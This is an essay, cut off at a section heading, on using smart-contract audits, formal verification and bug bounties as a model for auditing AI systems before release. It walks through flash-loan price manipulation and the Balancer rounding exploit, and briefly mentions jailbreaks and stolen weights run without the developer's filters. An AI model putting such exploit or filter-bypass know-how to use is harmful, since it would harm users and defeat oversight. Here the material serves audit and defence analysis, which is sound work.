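# Smart-contract audits and formal verification as a template for auditing AI systems before deployment

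## Smart contracts, trained models and the case for comparing them

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets and runs exactly as written. Because smart contracts hold large sums and anyone can attack their public code, their builders use independent audits, mathematical proofs and cash rewards for people who report flaws. AI developers also release software that many people rely on and some people attack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Smart-contract practices are one possible template for closing that gap. They would have to supply pre-deployment assurance, meaning evidence that a system is acceptably safe, gathered before release and checked by someone other than the builder.

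### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, mainly records payments. Ethereum, launched in 2015, also stores programs. When a user's transaction calls one of these programs, every validating computer runs the same code. As IEEE's *Smart Contracts* describes, they must all produce the same output before the ledger records the result. The user pays for each operation, which keeps a program from running forever.

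The ethereum.org guide *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a contract to a vending machine, where a given input guarantees a given output. Anyone can inspect the terms before using the contract, and the guide adds that nobody can change the code after its creation. Many projects get round this by sending users through one contract to a second one that the project can replace, so a service can change even if its individual contracts can't.

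Financial services of this kind are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. A DeFi protocol is a service, such as lending or exchange, made of smart contracts and the keys, price feeds and websites used with them. A key is a secret number that authorises transactions.

### How a lending pool works

Aave is the largest DeFi protocol. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) puts its holdings at about $34 billion in July 2025, nearly a quarter of everything deposited in DeFi. Lenders deposit a currency into a shared pool and receive tokens that they can later redeem for the deposit plus interest. According to Aave's documentation, the interest rate rises as borrowers use more of the pool, and rises steeply once use passes a target level, so that the pool does not run out. Borrowers give no name, so nobody can check their credit or sue them. Each borrower must instead lock up collateral worth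 more than the loan.

A number called the health factor tracks whether the collateral still suffices:

health factor = (units of collateral × price × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is a fraction set separately for each kind of collateral. If the health factor drops below one, any outsider may carry out a liquidation, repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus.

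*Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) reduces the arrangement to two traders and two dates. The figures in this example are invented. Trader A deposits 20,000 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Trader B deposits 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, at $2,000 each, and borrows 12,000 USDC. With a threshold of 0.8, B's health factor is 0.8 × 20,000 ÷ 12,000, or 1.33. It falls to one when ether drops to $1,500. At $1,400 it is 0.93, so a liquidator repays 6,000 USDC of B's debt and, with a 5 per cent bonus, collects 4.5 ether worth $6,300. B is left with 5.5 ether against a debt of 6,000 USDC, which brings the health factor back to 1.03.

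If ether instead crashes suddenly to $1,000, B's collateral covers only about 9,500 USDC of repayment after liquidators take their bonus. The pool is left short about 2,500 USDC that belonged to lenders like A. Chiu and Danisman found no such bad debt in the third version of Aave on Ethereum in 2024. By comparison, 0.59 per cent of loans at five major US banks were non-performing that year.

All of this depends on the price of ether, which the contract cannot look up. The ethereum.org guide *Oracles* explains that if each computer fetched the price from the internet, they could get different figures and end up with different versions of the ledger. An oracle is a service that places outside data on the blockchain, where every computer reads the same number. If that number is wrong, the lending contract will approve loans and liquidations that make no economic sense, even if its own code has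 no errors.

Flash loans make false prices cheap to produce. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the network reverses the whole transaction, including the loan. A borrower can take as much as the whole lending pool. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) gives the fee on Aave's third version as 0.05 per cent, so borrowing $10 million costs $5,000. Borrowers ordinarily use flash loans for arbitrage. They buy a token on an exchange where it is cheap, sell it where it is more expensive, repay the loan and keep the difference. The Bank of Canada's *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* counts more than $2 trillion of flash lending in 2024.

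An attacker can also use a flash loan to buy up a thinly traded token, which pushes up its price on the exchange that an oracle reads. The attacker then posts the token as collateral at the inflated price, borrows sound assets against it, repays the flash loan and leaves the pool holding a token worth far less than the debt. Every contract involved may have run exactly as written. Flash loans also help attackers crash a price. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* recounts a 2021 flash loan attack that sent a token called Bunny from $146 to $6.17 and earned the attacker $3 million.

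### From training to an AI system

A trained model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers fitted to data. A large language model has many billions of them. It converts text into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

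Training improves them in small steps. The training program shows the network a passage and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that really came next. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

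new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. After a vast number of steps on general text, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Programmers choose the data and write the training procedure, but they never write a rule such as "do not help with a burglary" into the weights. If the model behaves as though it had such a rule, the cause is somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody set by hand.

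Users seldom interact with a model alone. A developer adds standing instructions, filters that screen requests and answers, and tools such as a web browser. Surrounding software may also route a request to one of several models. The AI system includes the models and all of these additions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an examiner who tests one component in isolation can reach a wrong conclusion about the whole system. The same is true of a lending pool, which may have sound contracts but an unreliable price feed.

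How the developer releases the model also matters. Developers can change or withdraw a hosted model because it runs on their servers, but they cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published its weights.

### The usual safeguards

Smart-contract projects that take security seriously follow a fairly settled order of checks. In *A Comprehensive Smart Contract Audit Readiness Guide*, the audit firm OpenZeppelin asks for tests that cover at least 90 per cent of the code before an audit starts, and suggests fuzzing for more advanced projects. The auditor and client then agree on the scope, meaning the exact components and versions to be examined. The auditor looks for weaknesses and reports them, the client fixes them, and the auditor can check the fixes on request. OpenZeppelin advises holding the audit before deployment, but only once the code is mature.

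| Safeguard | What it does for a contract | Nearest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the code on chosen cases with known right answers | Benchmarks and the developer's own evaluations |
| Fuzzing | Runs the code on very many generated inputs in search of a violated property | Automated red-teaming, which generates prompts in search of forbidden answers |
| Audit | Independent experts examine a named version for a limited time and report | Third-party assessment before release |
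| Formal verification | A machine-checked proof that the code meets a precise statement of requirements, under stated assumptions | Proofs about small networks, or about the ordinary code around a model |
| Audit contest | Many reviewers examine the same code for a fixed period and share a prize | Public red-teaming competitions |
| Bug bounty | A standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it | Payments for reported jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's restrictions |
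| Monitoring | Watches live transactions for signs of attack | Watches live use for misuse and changed behaviour |

The audit firm zkSecurity observes that most projects use only a few of the layers on this list, typically tests and fuzzing, one or more outside audits before a major release, and perhaps a bug bounty and some monitoring. The full list grew out of failures. In June 2016 an attacker drained much of The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, by making one contract call back into another before the first call had finished. Two days later Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, wrote in the Ethereum Foundation's *Thinking smart contract security* (2016) that progress would be "layered, incremental, and necessarily dependent on defense-in-depth". He expected more bugs and did not expect any single technology to end them.

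### Who has made the comparison

No one appears to have developed the comparison at length. The most thorough recent proposal for auditing AI developers, by Brundage and colleagues, has an appendix of lessons from six fields: food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. It does not include smart contracts. The closest field it covers is penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system with its owner's permission. In that entry, the proposal recommends bug-bounty programmes as a complement, with payment tied to the impact of the flaw, which corresponds to only one row of the table above.

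Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, borrow the enforcement of rules from smart contracts, but not the practice of auditing them. Their "provable contract", which they describe as a generalisation of the smart contract, is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it permits a physical action, such as a drone taking off or a graphics processor running a program. They also expect, in a view they call controversial, that powerful programs with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and conventional code with a proof attached would then carry them out. On that view, formal verification applies to AI only after someone has replaced the network with conventional code, which is a much larger demand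 than an audit before release. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, had already presented smart contracts as a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints on AI systems.

*Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies lessons from software security to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. One reader replied that provably secure software is a considerably less impossible goal than many other parts of alignment. Another LessWrong post, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and the world, which an attacker can still exploit. The lending pool with a false price is an example of the second gap, which has already caused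 losses for contract builders.

Most writing that joins the two subjects is about using AI to check contracts, not about using contract audits as a model for checking AI. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers language models that audit contract code and hybrids that combine them with conventional program analysis.

### The argument in six premises

Since no standard statement of the argument exists, it helps to set one out in full.

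1. **Failure is costly and release is hard to undo.** No bank can reverse a theft from a lending pool, and nobody can recall published weights.
2. **A fixed artefact can be identified and examined beforehand.** For a contract this is the code at a given address on the blockchain. For an AI system it would be a particular set of weights with particular instructions, filters and tools.
3. **There are stated properties to check it against.** A pool's designers can require that no user ever withdraws more than the pool owes that user. A property that must hold in every state the system can reach is an invariant. A specification is the precise statement of everything the system must and must not do.
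4. **What is found in examination predicts behaviour in use.** A contract gives the same result whenever the starting state and the input are the same. Examiners of a model see its answers to some prompts and have to draw conclusions about others.
5. **Outsiders have the means and the motive to find flaws and report them.** Public code supplies the means. The money in the pool supplies a motive too, though it is a motive to steal as well as to report.
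6. **The practice lowers losses where it is used.**

The conclusion is that a similar practice should precede the release of AI systems.

The argument may fail because a premise holds for contracts but not for trained models, or because the premise is doubtful even for contracts. The claim about losses is open to doubt even for contracts, and some of the people who built the practice now share that doubt. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer I Now Consider All of DeFi Unsafe* reports that OpenZeppelin's co-founder Manuel Aráoz reached that view of DeFi in 2026 because AI models have become so good at finding flaws.

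The argument can still partly hold if one of its premises fails. If a developer can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, the audit before release matters less, and the developer can rely more on monitoring. Without a full specification, an auditor can still look for known kinds of flaw but can prove much less about the system.

The case for the comparison also depends on what "a similar practice" means. If it means only that independent experts should examine an AI system before its release, aviation and food safety are much older precedents. Smart contracts add proofs about the exact code that will run, source code that every attacker and reviewer can read, and standing rewards for reporting flaws that are large enough to compete with theft. The comparison is worth making to the extent that these features, or workable substitutes, carry over to trained models.

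## What an audit examines and what it leaves out

A smart-contract audit covers one version of some source code. Many of the largest thefts from audited projects began outside that code, with a later version, a setting, a connected contract or a person authorised to sign transactions.

### The steps of a contract audit

*Bera Bex Security Review* (Goiriz, 2024) documents an audit of BEX, an exchange that the blockchain project Berachain had built from the code of an older exchange, Balancer v2. Berachain hired Spearbit, a network of freelance security engineers, to review BEX for about three weeks in autumn 2024.

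Auditors first specify which version of the code they are reviewing. Programmers keep code in a repository that records every change. Each recorded state, or commit, has an identifier computed from its contents, so altering even one character changes the identifier. Spearbit named a single commit and warned that any modification would require a new review.

The client and auditor have to agree on a threat model as well as the scope. The threat model sets out who might attack, what they can do and whom the auditors may assume to be honest. On a public blockchain an attacker can call any open function, watch other people's pending transactions and take out flash loans. Auditors often assume that administrators are honest but careless. Two of Spearbit's findings concerned an administrator who forgets to enter the address that collects fees, or enters a blank one.

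Spearbit's audit excluded deployment scripts, the programs that put contracts on the blockchain and choose their initial settings. One setting was the period after launch during which the team could pause a pool in an emergency, 90 days by default. Balancer's team had found the first vulnerability in its central contract two years after launch. Spearbit's reviewers recommended a much longer period, but they could not check whether Berachain's script would set one.

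The review itself combines reading with tools. Auditors go through the code by hand, looking for places where the program does something its designers did not intend, and run fuzzers and other software to search for cases that a reader would miss. They then grade each finding by its likely impact and by how likely an attack is. Spearbit's grid is typical:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
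|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Critical | High | Medium |
| Medium likelihood | High | Medium | Low |
| Low likelihood | Medium | Low | Low |

High impact means a loss of more than 10 per cent of the protocol's assets, or serious harm to most users. Likelihood is the auditors' estimate of how easy and profitable an attack would be, made without any record of past frequencies. Because severity depends on both, a flaw that would empty the whole protocol, but only in circumstances the auditors think very rare, counts as medium. A client must fix critical and high findings, should fix medium ones and could fix low ones. Some firms use a further label when they cannot estimate likelihood. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 findings from six weeks of effort: three high, one medium, five low, ten informational and two of undetermined severity.

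Spearbit found ten issues in BEX, four low and six informational. Berachain fixed six and "acknowledged" the rest, which mostly meant accepting the risk and leaving the code unchanged. The auditors reviewed each fix, recorded the result and issued the report. Projects often publish such reports together. Balancer lists eleven audits of its second version by four firms and warns that some contracts changed after their audit.

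A certificate declares that an item has met a published standard, and none of these services amounts to one. An audit report lists findings but usually gives no pass mark, and Spearbit's includes a disclaimer that the review does not guarantee against a hack. Penetration testers who get into a running system have shown one way in, but a failed attempt shows little about whether the system is secure. A proof covers every possible input, but only for the property someone specified. Projects often buy several of these services, and the public calls a project "audited" regardless of which ones it bought.

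### The Balancer flaw in small numbers

Balancer lets people swap tokens held in pools. People who supply tokens to a pool receive shares in it, which are also tokens. A composable stable pool holds assets that trade at near parity or at a known exchange rate, such as ether and a token representing staked ether (ether locked up to help run the network). Traders can also buy and sell the pool's own shares in these pools.

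Ethereum contracts store amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit, 10<sup>18</sup> to one ether, so they have to round any fractional result up or down. The usual rule is to round in the pool's favour, and Balancer's code broke this rule in one place.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give figures from one attack transaction. The attacker requested 17 units of a token that the pool valued at about 1.058 ether each. The pool should have valued the withdrawal at 17 × 1.058, or about 17.99 ether, but it dropped the fraction and used 17, which was 5.5 per cent too low. On a withdrawal of 17 million units, the same rounding would have dropped 0.95 from 17,988,250.95, an error of one part in 19 million.

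Seventeen units of ether are worth far less than a billionth of a cent, so a single trade of this kind could never pay. The attacker made the error matter by shrinking the pool first:

1. Balancer settles a batch of swaps only at the end, so the attacker could spend pool shares without owning any.
2. The attacker swapped these borrowed shares for the pool's assets until hardly anything was left in it.
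3. With 18 units of a token remaining, the attacker took out 17. The dropped fraction was now a noticeable part of everything in the pool, so the pool's computed value fell, and with it the price of a share.
4. Another swap restored the balances, and the attacker repeated the sequence.
5. The attacker bought back shares at the depressed price, repaid the debt and kept the difference.

*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) counts 65 repetitions within one transaction. If each had cut the share price by an illustrative 5 per cent, the final price would have been 0.95<sup>65</sup>, or under 4 per cent, of the starting price.

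The attacks began on 3 November 2025. Barda and colleagues put the loss at $128.64 million. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer later said that attackers stole $121.1 million, of which Balancer and volunteer rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million.

### How the flaw passed eleven audits

The rounding did no harm when OpenZeppelin first audited Balancer v2 in February and March 2021. The multiplier in the calculation, called the scaling factor, only adjusted for the number of decimal places in each token, so there was no fraction to round off. A comment in the code warned that this would change if anyone overrode the scaling factor. From July 2021, Balancer's programmers overrode it in several new kinds of pool to include an exchange rate.

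Brener and colleagues stress that neither of OpenZeppelin's audits covered these pools. The second ran from 23 August to 10 September 2021 and covered changes to the ordinary stable pool and its mathematics. On 1 September, during the audit, the programmers added linear pools, which had the new factor, to the same repository. On 20 September, ten days after the audit ended, they added what they later renamed the composable stable pool. An assumption behind the rounding function no longer held, although the function itself had not changed.

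Trail of Bits came closer. According to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, its reviewers examined the linear pools in October 2021 and reported a rounding problem in how they used Stable Math, a shared library that computes prices. Balancer lists the composable pool, under its original name, in the scope of the same review. The reviewers could not tell whether the problem was exploitable in the linear pools as configured, so they marked the finding "undetermined severity" and recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the composable stable pools, but Stable Math was explicitly out of scope. Trail of Bits now confirms that the attacker used the vulnerability it had reported in 2021.

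Including the library might not have been enough, because Brener and colleagues locate the root cause in the scaling step, which runs before the library does. But an auditor who leaves out the price calculation has little chance of seeing what one lost unit does to a share price. The severity label may have done more harm. Spearbit's grid lists actions for high and low findings, but none for a finding whose likelihood nobody can estimate. In its defence, Trail of Bits points out that few people in 2021 considered rounding a serious danger, and that the largest thefts of that year had other causes.

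That defence is weaker for later years. In August 2023 an outside researcher reported a related rounding error in Balancer's linear pools. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes an attack much like the later one, in which the attacker borrows shares, reduces the pool to almost nothing, exploits the rounding many times and repays cheaply. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million and got most of the at-risk money out within 48 hours. A version of the error remained in the composable stable pools for two more years.

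Formal verification did not catch it either. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) summarises work that the verification firm carried out between June and September 2022. It names a commit and three files, and it states that the contracts are correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains what the central rules were:

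- Users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares unless the pool's total assets increase.

The attacker did not need to break either rule. The pool miscalculated its own value, which made existing shares cheap without creating any from nothing. In hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than before, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. The firm also says that it had replaced the Stable Math functions with abstractions to simplify the proofs, and that this can hide small errors that compound. An auditor working in the same months of 2022 as Certora had also left the Stable Math library out of its review.

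These accounts come from firms with reputations to protect, and each firm stresses the limits of its own assignment. But the dates and exclusions they cite are specific enough to check against the published reports, and they show that four competent firms can examine a project without anyone being responsible for the whole. OpenZeppelin, which sells long-term security partnerships, recommends that projects have such a partner follow every change.

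When Spearbit reviewed BEX, the exchange built from Balancer's code, it listed Balancer's earlier rounding bugs, including one in the composable stable pools, and asked Berachain to document how it dealt with each. Spearbit rated the finding low severity, and Berachain acknowledged it. A year later, the Balancer exploit hit BEX too. The rekt.news article *Balancer* recounts that a friendly hacker rescued $12.86 million, which the project later recovered, and that Berachain had to alter its blockchain by emergency agreement to undo the damage.

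### Kelp DAO, Drift and the losses outside scope

Neither of the two largest thefts of early 2026 involved a code flaw. One was from a bridge that Kelp DAO used to move its token, rsETH, between blockchains. A bridge releases tokens on one blockchain when it receives evidence of a matching event on another. Auditors had repeatedly checked the contracts that Kelp DAO's bridge ran on, but its settings let a single outside verifier approve a message. *Lessons Not Learned*, a 2026 study of bridge thefts, reports that the attacker corrupted the data feed that the verifier used to read the other blockchain. The verifier then approved a false message, and on 18 April the bridge released $292 million of tokens, as its code required.

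*Lessons Not Learned* (2026) adds that the setting was visible on the blockchain beforehand. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that the setting reflected an assumption that this one verifier would approve only valid messages, and that no contract audit had this assumption in scope. The firm sells the kind of whole-system modelling it recommends, but its diagnosis doesn't depend on the product, because a reviewer who had asked what would happen if the verifier failed would have found no other safeguard.

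The weak point at Drift Protocol, a derivatives trading platform, was the people who held its multisig, an arrangement in which several people must sign before an administrative action takes effect. Attackers spent weeks deceiving them to gain that authority, then introduced their own collateral and controlled the settings for its price. The attack caused $285 million in losses.

Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, tried to measure how common such cases are. They collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, with $939.86 million in total losses, and searched for every public audit report that predated each one. They found reports for 68 incidents and checked whether the attacker's path in each ran through code that at least one audit had covered.

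In 46 of the 68 cases, the attack path lay outside the scope of every audit. In 20 it lay inside at least one, and in two the evidence was inconclusive. The 46 outside cases accounted for 94.4 per cent of the losses. Most of those losses came from Kelp DAO and Drift, and excluding these two incidents lowers the share to 72.1 per cent. The outside cases make up about two-thirds of all incidents whether or not those two are included.

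The broad "outside" category includes stolen keys and a tampered website script, but also contracts that nobody had audited and code that the project deployed later. A wider audit of the ordinary kind could have covered the contracts, but keys and websites need different expertise. The "inside" category is also rough, because one relevant review is enough for an incident to count. The Balancer theft would probably have counted as inside because of the October 2021 finding, although later reviews excluded the library.

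The data contain only projects that suffered an attack, so they cannot show whether audits lower risk. One person judged the scope of each incident, and no second person did so independently for comparison. Two of the three authors work for ack3, a company whose reviews extend beyond the agreed code, so the result suits their business. The dataset is public, so others can redo the classification.

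In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026), who works at the audit firm Oak Security, compared 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 firms with 218 thefts, worth $7.76 billion, between January 2022 and 27 March 2026. The period ends just before the Drift and Kelp DAO thefts.

| Kind of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
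| Access control (the wrong person can call a function) | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| False or manipulated prices | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Re-entrancy (the flaw that emptied The DAO) | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | negligible | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and deception together make up 43.9 per cent of the losses. As Beyer recognises, part of the contrast follows from the definitions, because an auditor cannot find a stolen key by reading source code. The figure for logic errors may be low because auditors find most of them and clients fix them before anyone can steal, but the comparison does not show whether the audits prevented thefts or were wasted effort.

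One theft also has a large effect on the totals. In February 2025 attackers took about $1.4 billion from Bybit, a conventional cryptocurrency exchange, by tricking staff into approving a disguised change to a wallet contract. Without that theft, the share of losses due to stolen keys and deception falls to about 31 per cent, which is still the largest of any category in the data.

Beyer also lists the twelve largest thefts from projects with a public audit and places nine of them outside the usual scope of a contract audit. Eight would be a fairer count, because the ninth appears to be Rari, a lending protocol that lost $80 million to re-entrancy, an ordinary code flaw. The list also omits Balancer, which lost more than several of the projects included. The broad pattern still holds, and *Lessons Not Learned* supports it with separate data on 72 bridge incidents. It finds that code defects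 caused most of the early losses, but that failures in keys, settings and outside infrastructure have caused most of the losses since 2023.

### What the scope of an AI assessment would have to fix

The case for auditing AI systems like smart contracts depends on having a fixed artefact to examine. For a contract, a commit serves this purpose well, and anyone can compare the audited source with the code running on the blockchain. An AI system has no single equivalent identifier, so the assessor would have to record several components separately to specify what was tested.

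| Component | What to record | A change that would undermine the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash, meaning a short fingerprint computed from the file | Further training under the same product name |
| System prompt | The exact text of the developer's standing instructions | New instructions, or extra ones from a business customer |
| Filters | The version of each filter and the score at which it blocks | A looser threshold after users complain about refusals |
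| Tools | Each tool and what it may do | Permission to send e-mail or spend money |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and how long the model may work | A longer working time, or a setting that favours less likely words |

Suppose an assessor sends 100 dangerous requests to the bare model and gets 30 harmful answers, then sends the same requests through the finished product, which includes a filter, and gets two. Both results could be correct because they describe different systems. If the developer later relaxes the filter, the second result no longer describes the product, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Relying on it would be a mistake similar to the one Balancer's programmers made when they changed the scaling factor but left the rounding function unchanged.

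The assessor also needs a threat model. A curious teenager, a criminal with a thousand accounts and a customer who may retrain the model pose different risks, and a system that withstands the first may not withstand the others. Here too, the report would need to state which of them the assessor considered.

Even a complete record is harder for outsiders to use. People who download an open-weight model can compute the hash of their copy, but they choose their own prompt, filters and tools, so they can learn little about their own system from an assessment of the developer's product. Users of a hosted model normally cannot see which weights or filters handled their request, so they have to trust the developer that the assessor tested the same ones.

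Some risks lie outside the model, whatever its settings. A thief who copies the weights can run them without the developer's filters, much as someone with a stolen key can bypass sound contract code. Staff may use a new model for months before customers do, so an assessment timed for public release comes too late to cover that period. Test prompts can't measure how managers decide whether to delay a launch or overrule a warning. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole organisation, including its information security, internal deployment, computing hardware and safety decisions, as well as misuse and unintended behaviour of its systems.

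Current practice is much narrower. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. The proposal sets four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest, which its authors regard as the peak of present practice, mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. The second takes a broader view of the company. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

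Contract audits can be too narrow in scope. Kelp DAO and Drift lost $577 million between them through problems that no review of the contract code would have resolved. A company-wide audit has the opposite weakness, because nobody can hash a safety culture as they can code, or show afterwards exactly what state it was in when the auditors examined it. One report could cover both if it separated what the assessors measured on an identified system from what they judged about the people and infrastructure around it. Gattermayer and colleagues want contract reports to list exclusions, privileged roles and outside dependencies alongside the commit. An AI report would similarly list the staff who can change the filters, the staff who can copy the weights, and the companies whose servers run the model. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when an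 assumption behind it fails.

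## Whether audits reduce hacks

The argument for copying smart-contract practice assumes that audits reduce losses. Published figures on audits among hacked projects seem to conflict. Halborn, which sells audits, reports in its 2025 list of the 100 largest DeFi hacks that only 20 per cent of the protocols had been audited, and that these accounted for 10.8 per cent of the money lost. Beyer found a public audit before 105 of 218 thefts (48 per cent), which accounted for about 55 per cent of losses.

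The two lists cover different events. Halborn's runs from 2014 to 2024 and includes only the largest hacks, while Beyer's starts in 2022 and includes the Bybit theft of 2025. Beyer counts Bybit as audited because auditors had reviewed its wallet contract, though they had not reviewed the screen on which staff approved the disguised change. Without Bybit, the audited share of Beyer's losses falls to about 45 per cent. The audited share of incidents also varies widely by year, from 70 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2025.

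### The missing denominator

Like the incidents that Gattermayer and colleagues collected, both lists contain only victims, so neither can show whether audits work. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) also counted the protocols that nobody hacked. Attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1 per cent) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5 per cent). Audited protocols were hit at about a quarter of the rate of unaudited ones, but still made up 41 per cent of the victims, not far from Beyer's figure, because they were 73 per cent of all the protocols. If audits had no connection with hacks, their share of the victims should also have been about 73 per cent.

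Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the chance of an exploit by a factor of four. Comparing the raw exploit rates of audited and unaudited projects doesn't establish that, because projects choose whether to buy an audit. A careful team may buy one and also write better code, which makes audits look more useful than they are. But if riskier projects buy more audits, the same comparison can hide a real benefit.

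Here is an invented example of the second case. Of 1,000 protocols, 200 are complex, lending money and relying on outside prices, and 800 are simple. An audit halves the risk of a hack for either kind. Three-quarters of the complex protocols have had one, but only a quarter of the simple ones have.

| | Audited | Hacked | Rate | Unaudited | Hacked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 150 | 15 | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
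| Simple | 200 | 2 | 1% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| All | 350 | 17 | 4.9% | 650 | 22 | 3.4% |

Every audit halved its buyer's risk, but audited protocols still had more hacks overall. Anyone who saw only the overall figures in the bottom row would conclude that audits are harmful.

### The largest study

Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, tried to correct for this problem. They linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and collected data on more than 300 security breaches. About 46 per cent of the protocols were audited before launch, and about 4 per cent were hacked within six months of launch.

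The protocols that bought audits differed from those that didn't. Before any adjustment, 25 per cent of audited protocols relied on an oracle, compared with 12 per cent of unaudited ones, and 34 per cent ran on several blockchains, compared with 16 per cent. Audited protocols also held more money and had raised more from investors.

The table gives the study's main estimates of how audits and bounty programmes relate to the chance of a hack. A positive estimate means a higher chance. The designs use different scales, so the signs of the estimates and their ratios to their standard errors can be compared across designs, but their sizes can't.

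| Comparison | Design | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit against none | Adjusted for known features | +0.304 | 0.157 |
| Any audit against none | Matched protocols | +0.145 | 0.173 |
| Any audit against none | FBI announcement | +0.382 | 1.582 |
| Top-tier audit against none | Adjusted for known features | +0.371 | 0.181 |
| Top-tier against other auditors | Heckman correction | +0.173 | 0.254 |
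| Top-tier against other auditors | Release of ChatGPT | −1.710 | 0.323 |
| Top-tier against other auditors | Mix of blockchains | −1.541 | 0.307 |
| Bounty programme against none | Release of ChatGPT | −0.279 | 0.132 |

The first estimate is in log odds. Odds are the probability of a hack divided by the probability of no hack, and an estimate of 0.304 multiplies them by e<sup>0.304</sup>, or 1.36. A protocol with a 4 per cent risk would have a risk of about 5.3 per cent if audited. Landsman and colleagues don't believe that audits cause hacks. They compare the result to how neighbourhoods with more crime tend to have more police stations.

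Their matched comparison paired each audited protocol with an unaudited one that had a similar estimated chance of buying an audit, based on its size, funding, use of oracles and other features. With 1,425 protocols in each group, the difference in hacks was no longer statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range from 18 per cent lower odds of a hack for audited protocols to 62 per cent higher. If matching removed all selection bias, that range would rule out a halving of the risk. But matching can balance only what the researchers measured, and they did not measure how well each team wrote its code.

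Instrumental variables are meant to deal with such unmeasured differences. An instrument is something that changes who buys an audit but affects hacks in no other way. In a simple case, the effect of an audit is the change in the hack rate divided by the change in the audit rate. If an announcement raised the audit rate by 10 percentage points and lowered the hack rate by half a point, each additional audit would have lowered the risk of a hack by 5 points on average.

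As an instrument for having any audit, the study used an August 2022 announcement in which the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol's code had been audited. Landsman and colleagues expected the announcement to matter most to protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, and these protocols did become 11 percentage points more likely to buy an audit. But the instrument is weak, because the squared ratio of this first estimate to its standard error is about six, and a common rule of thumb is that it should exceed ten. The resulting estimate for hacks has a standard error four times its own size, so it is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. Landsman and colleagues write that an audit "has no impact" on the probability of a breach, but this test shows only that they could not detect an impact.

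An average across all audits may also hide a useful effect. *Do We Agree on What an Audit Is* (2026), an analysis of 160 reports from 26 firms, found wide differences in how auditors define scope, label severity and check fixes. Thorough and cursory reviews both count as "audited" in the data. The data also include hacks caused by stolen keys and other problems that no code review covers. If a third of hacks would otherwise come through audited code, and audits prevented half of those, the total would fall by only a sixth, an effect just small enough to go undetected in the matched comparison.

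### Do better auditors do better?

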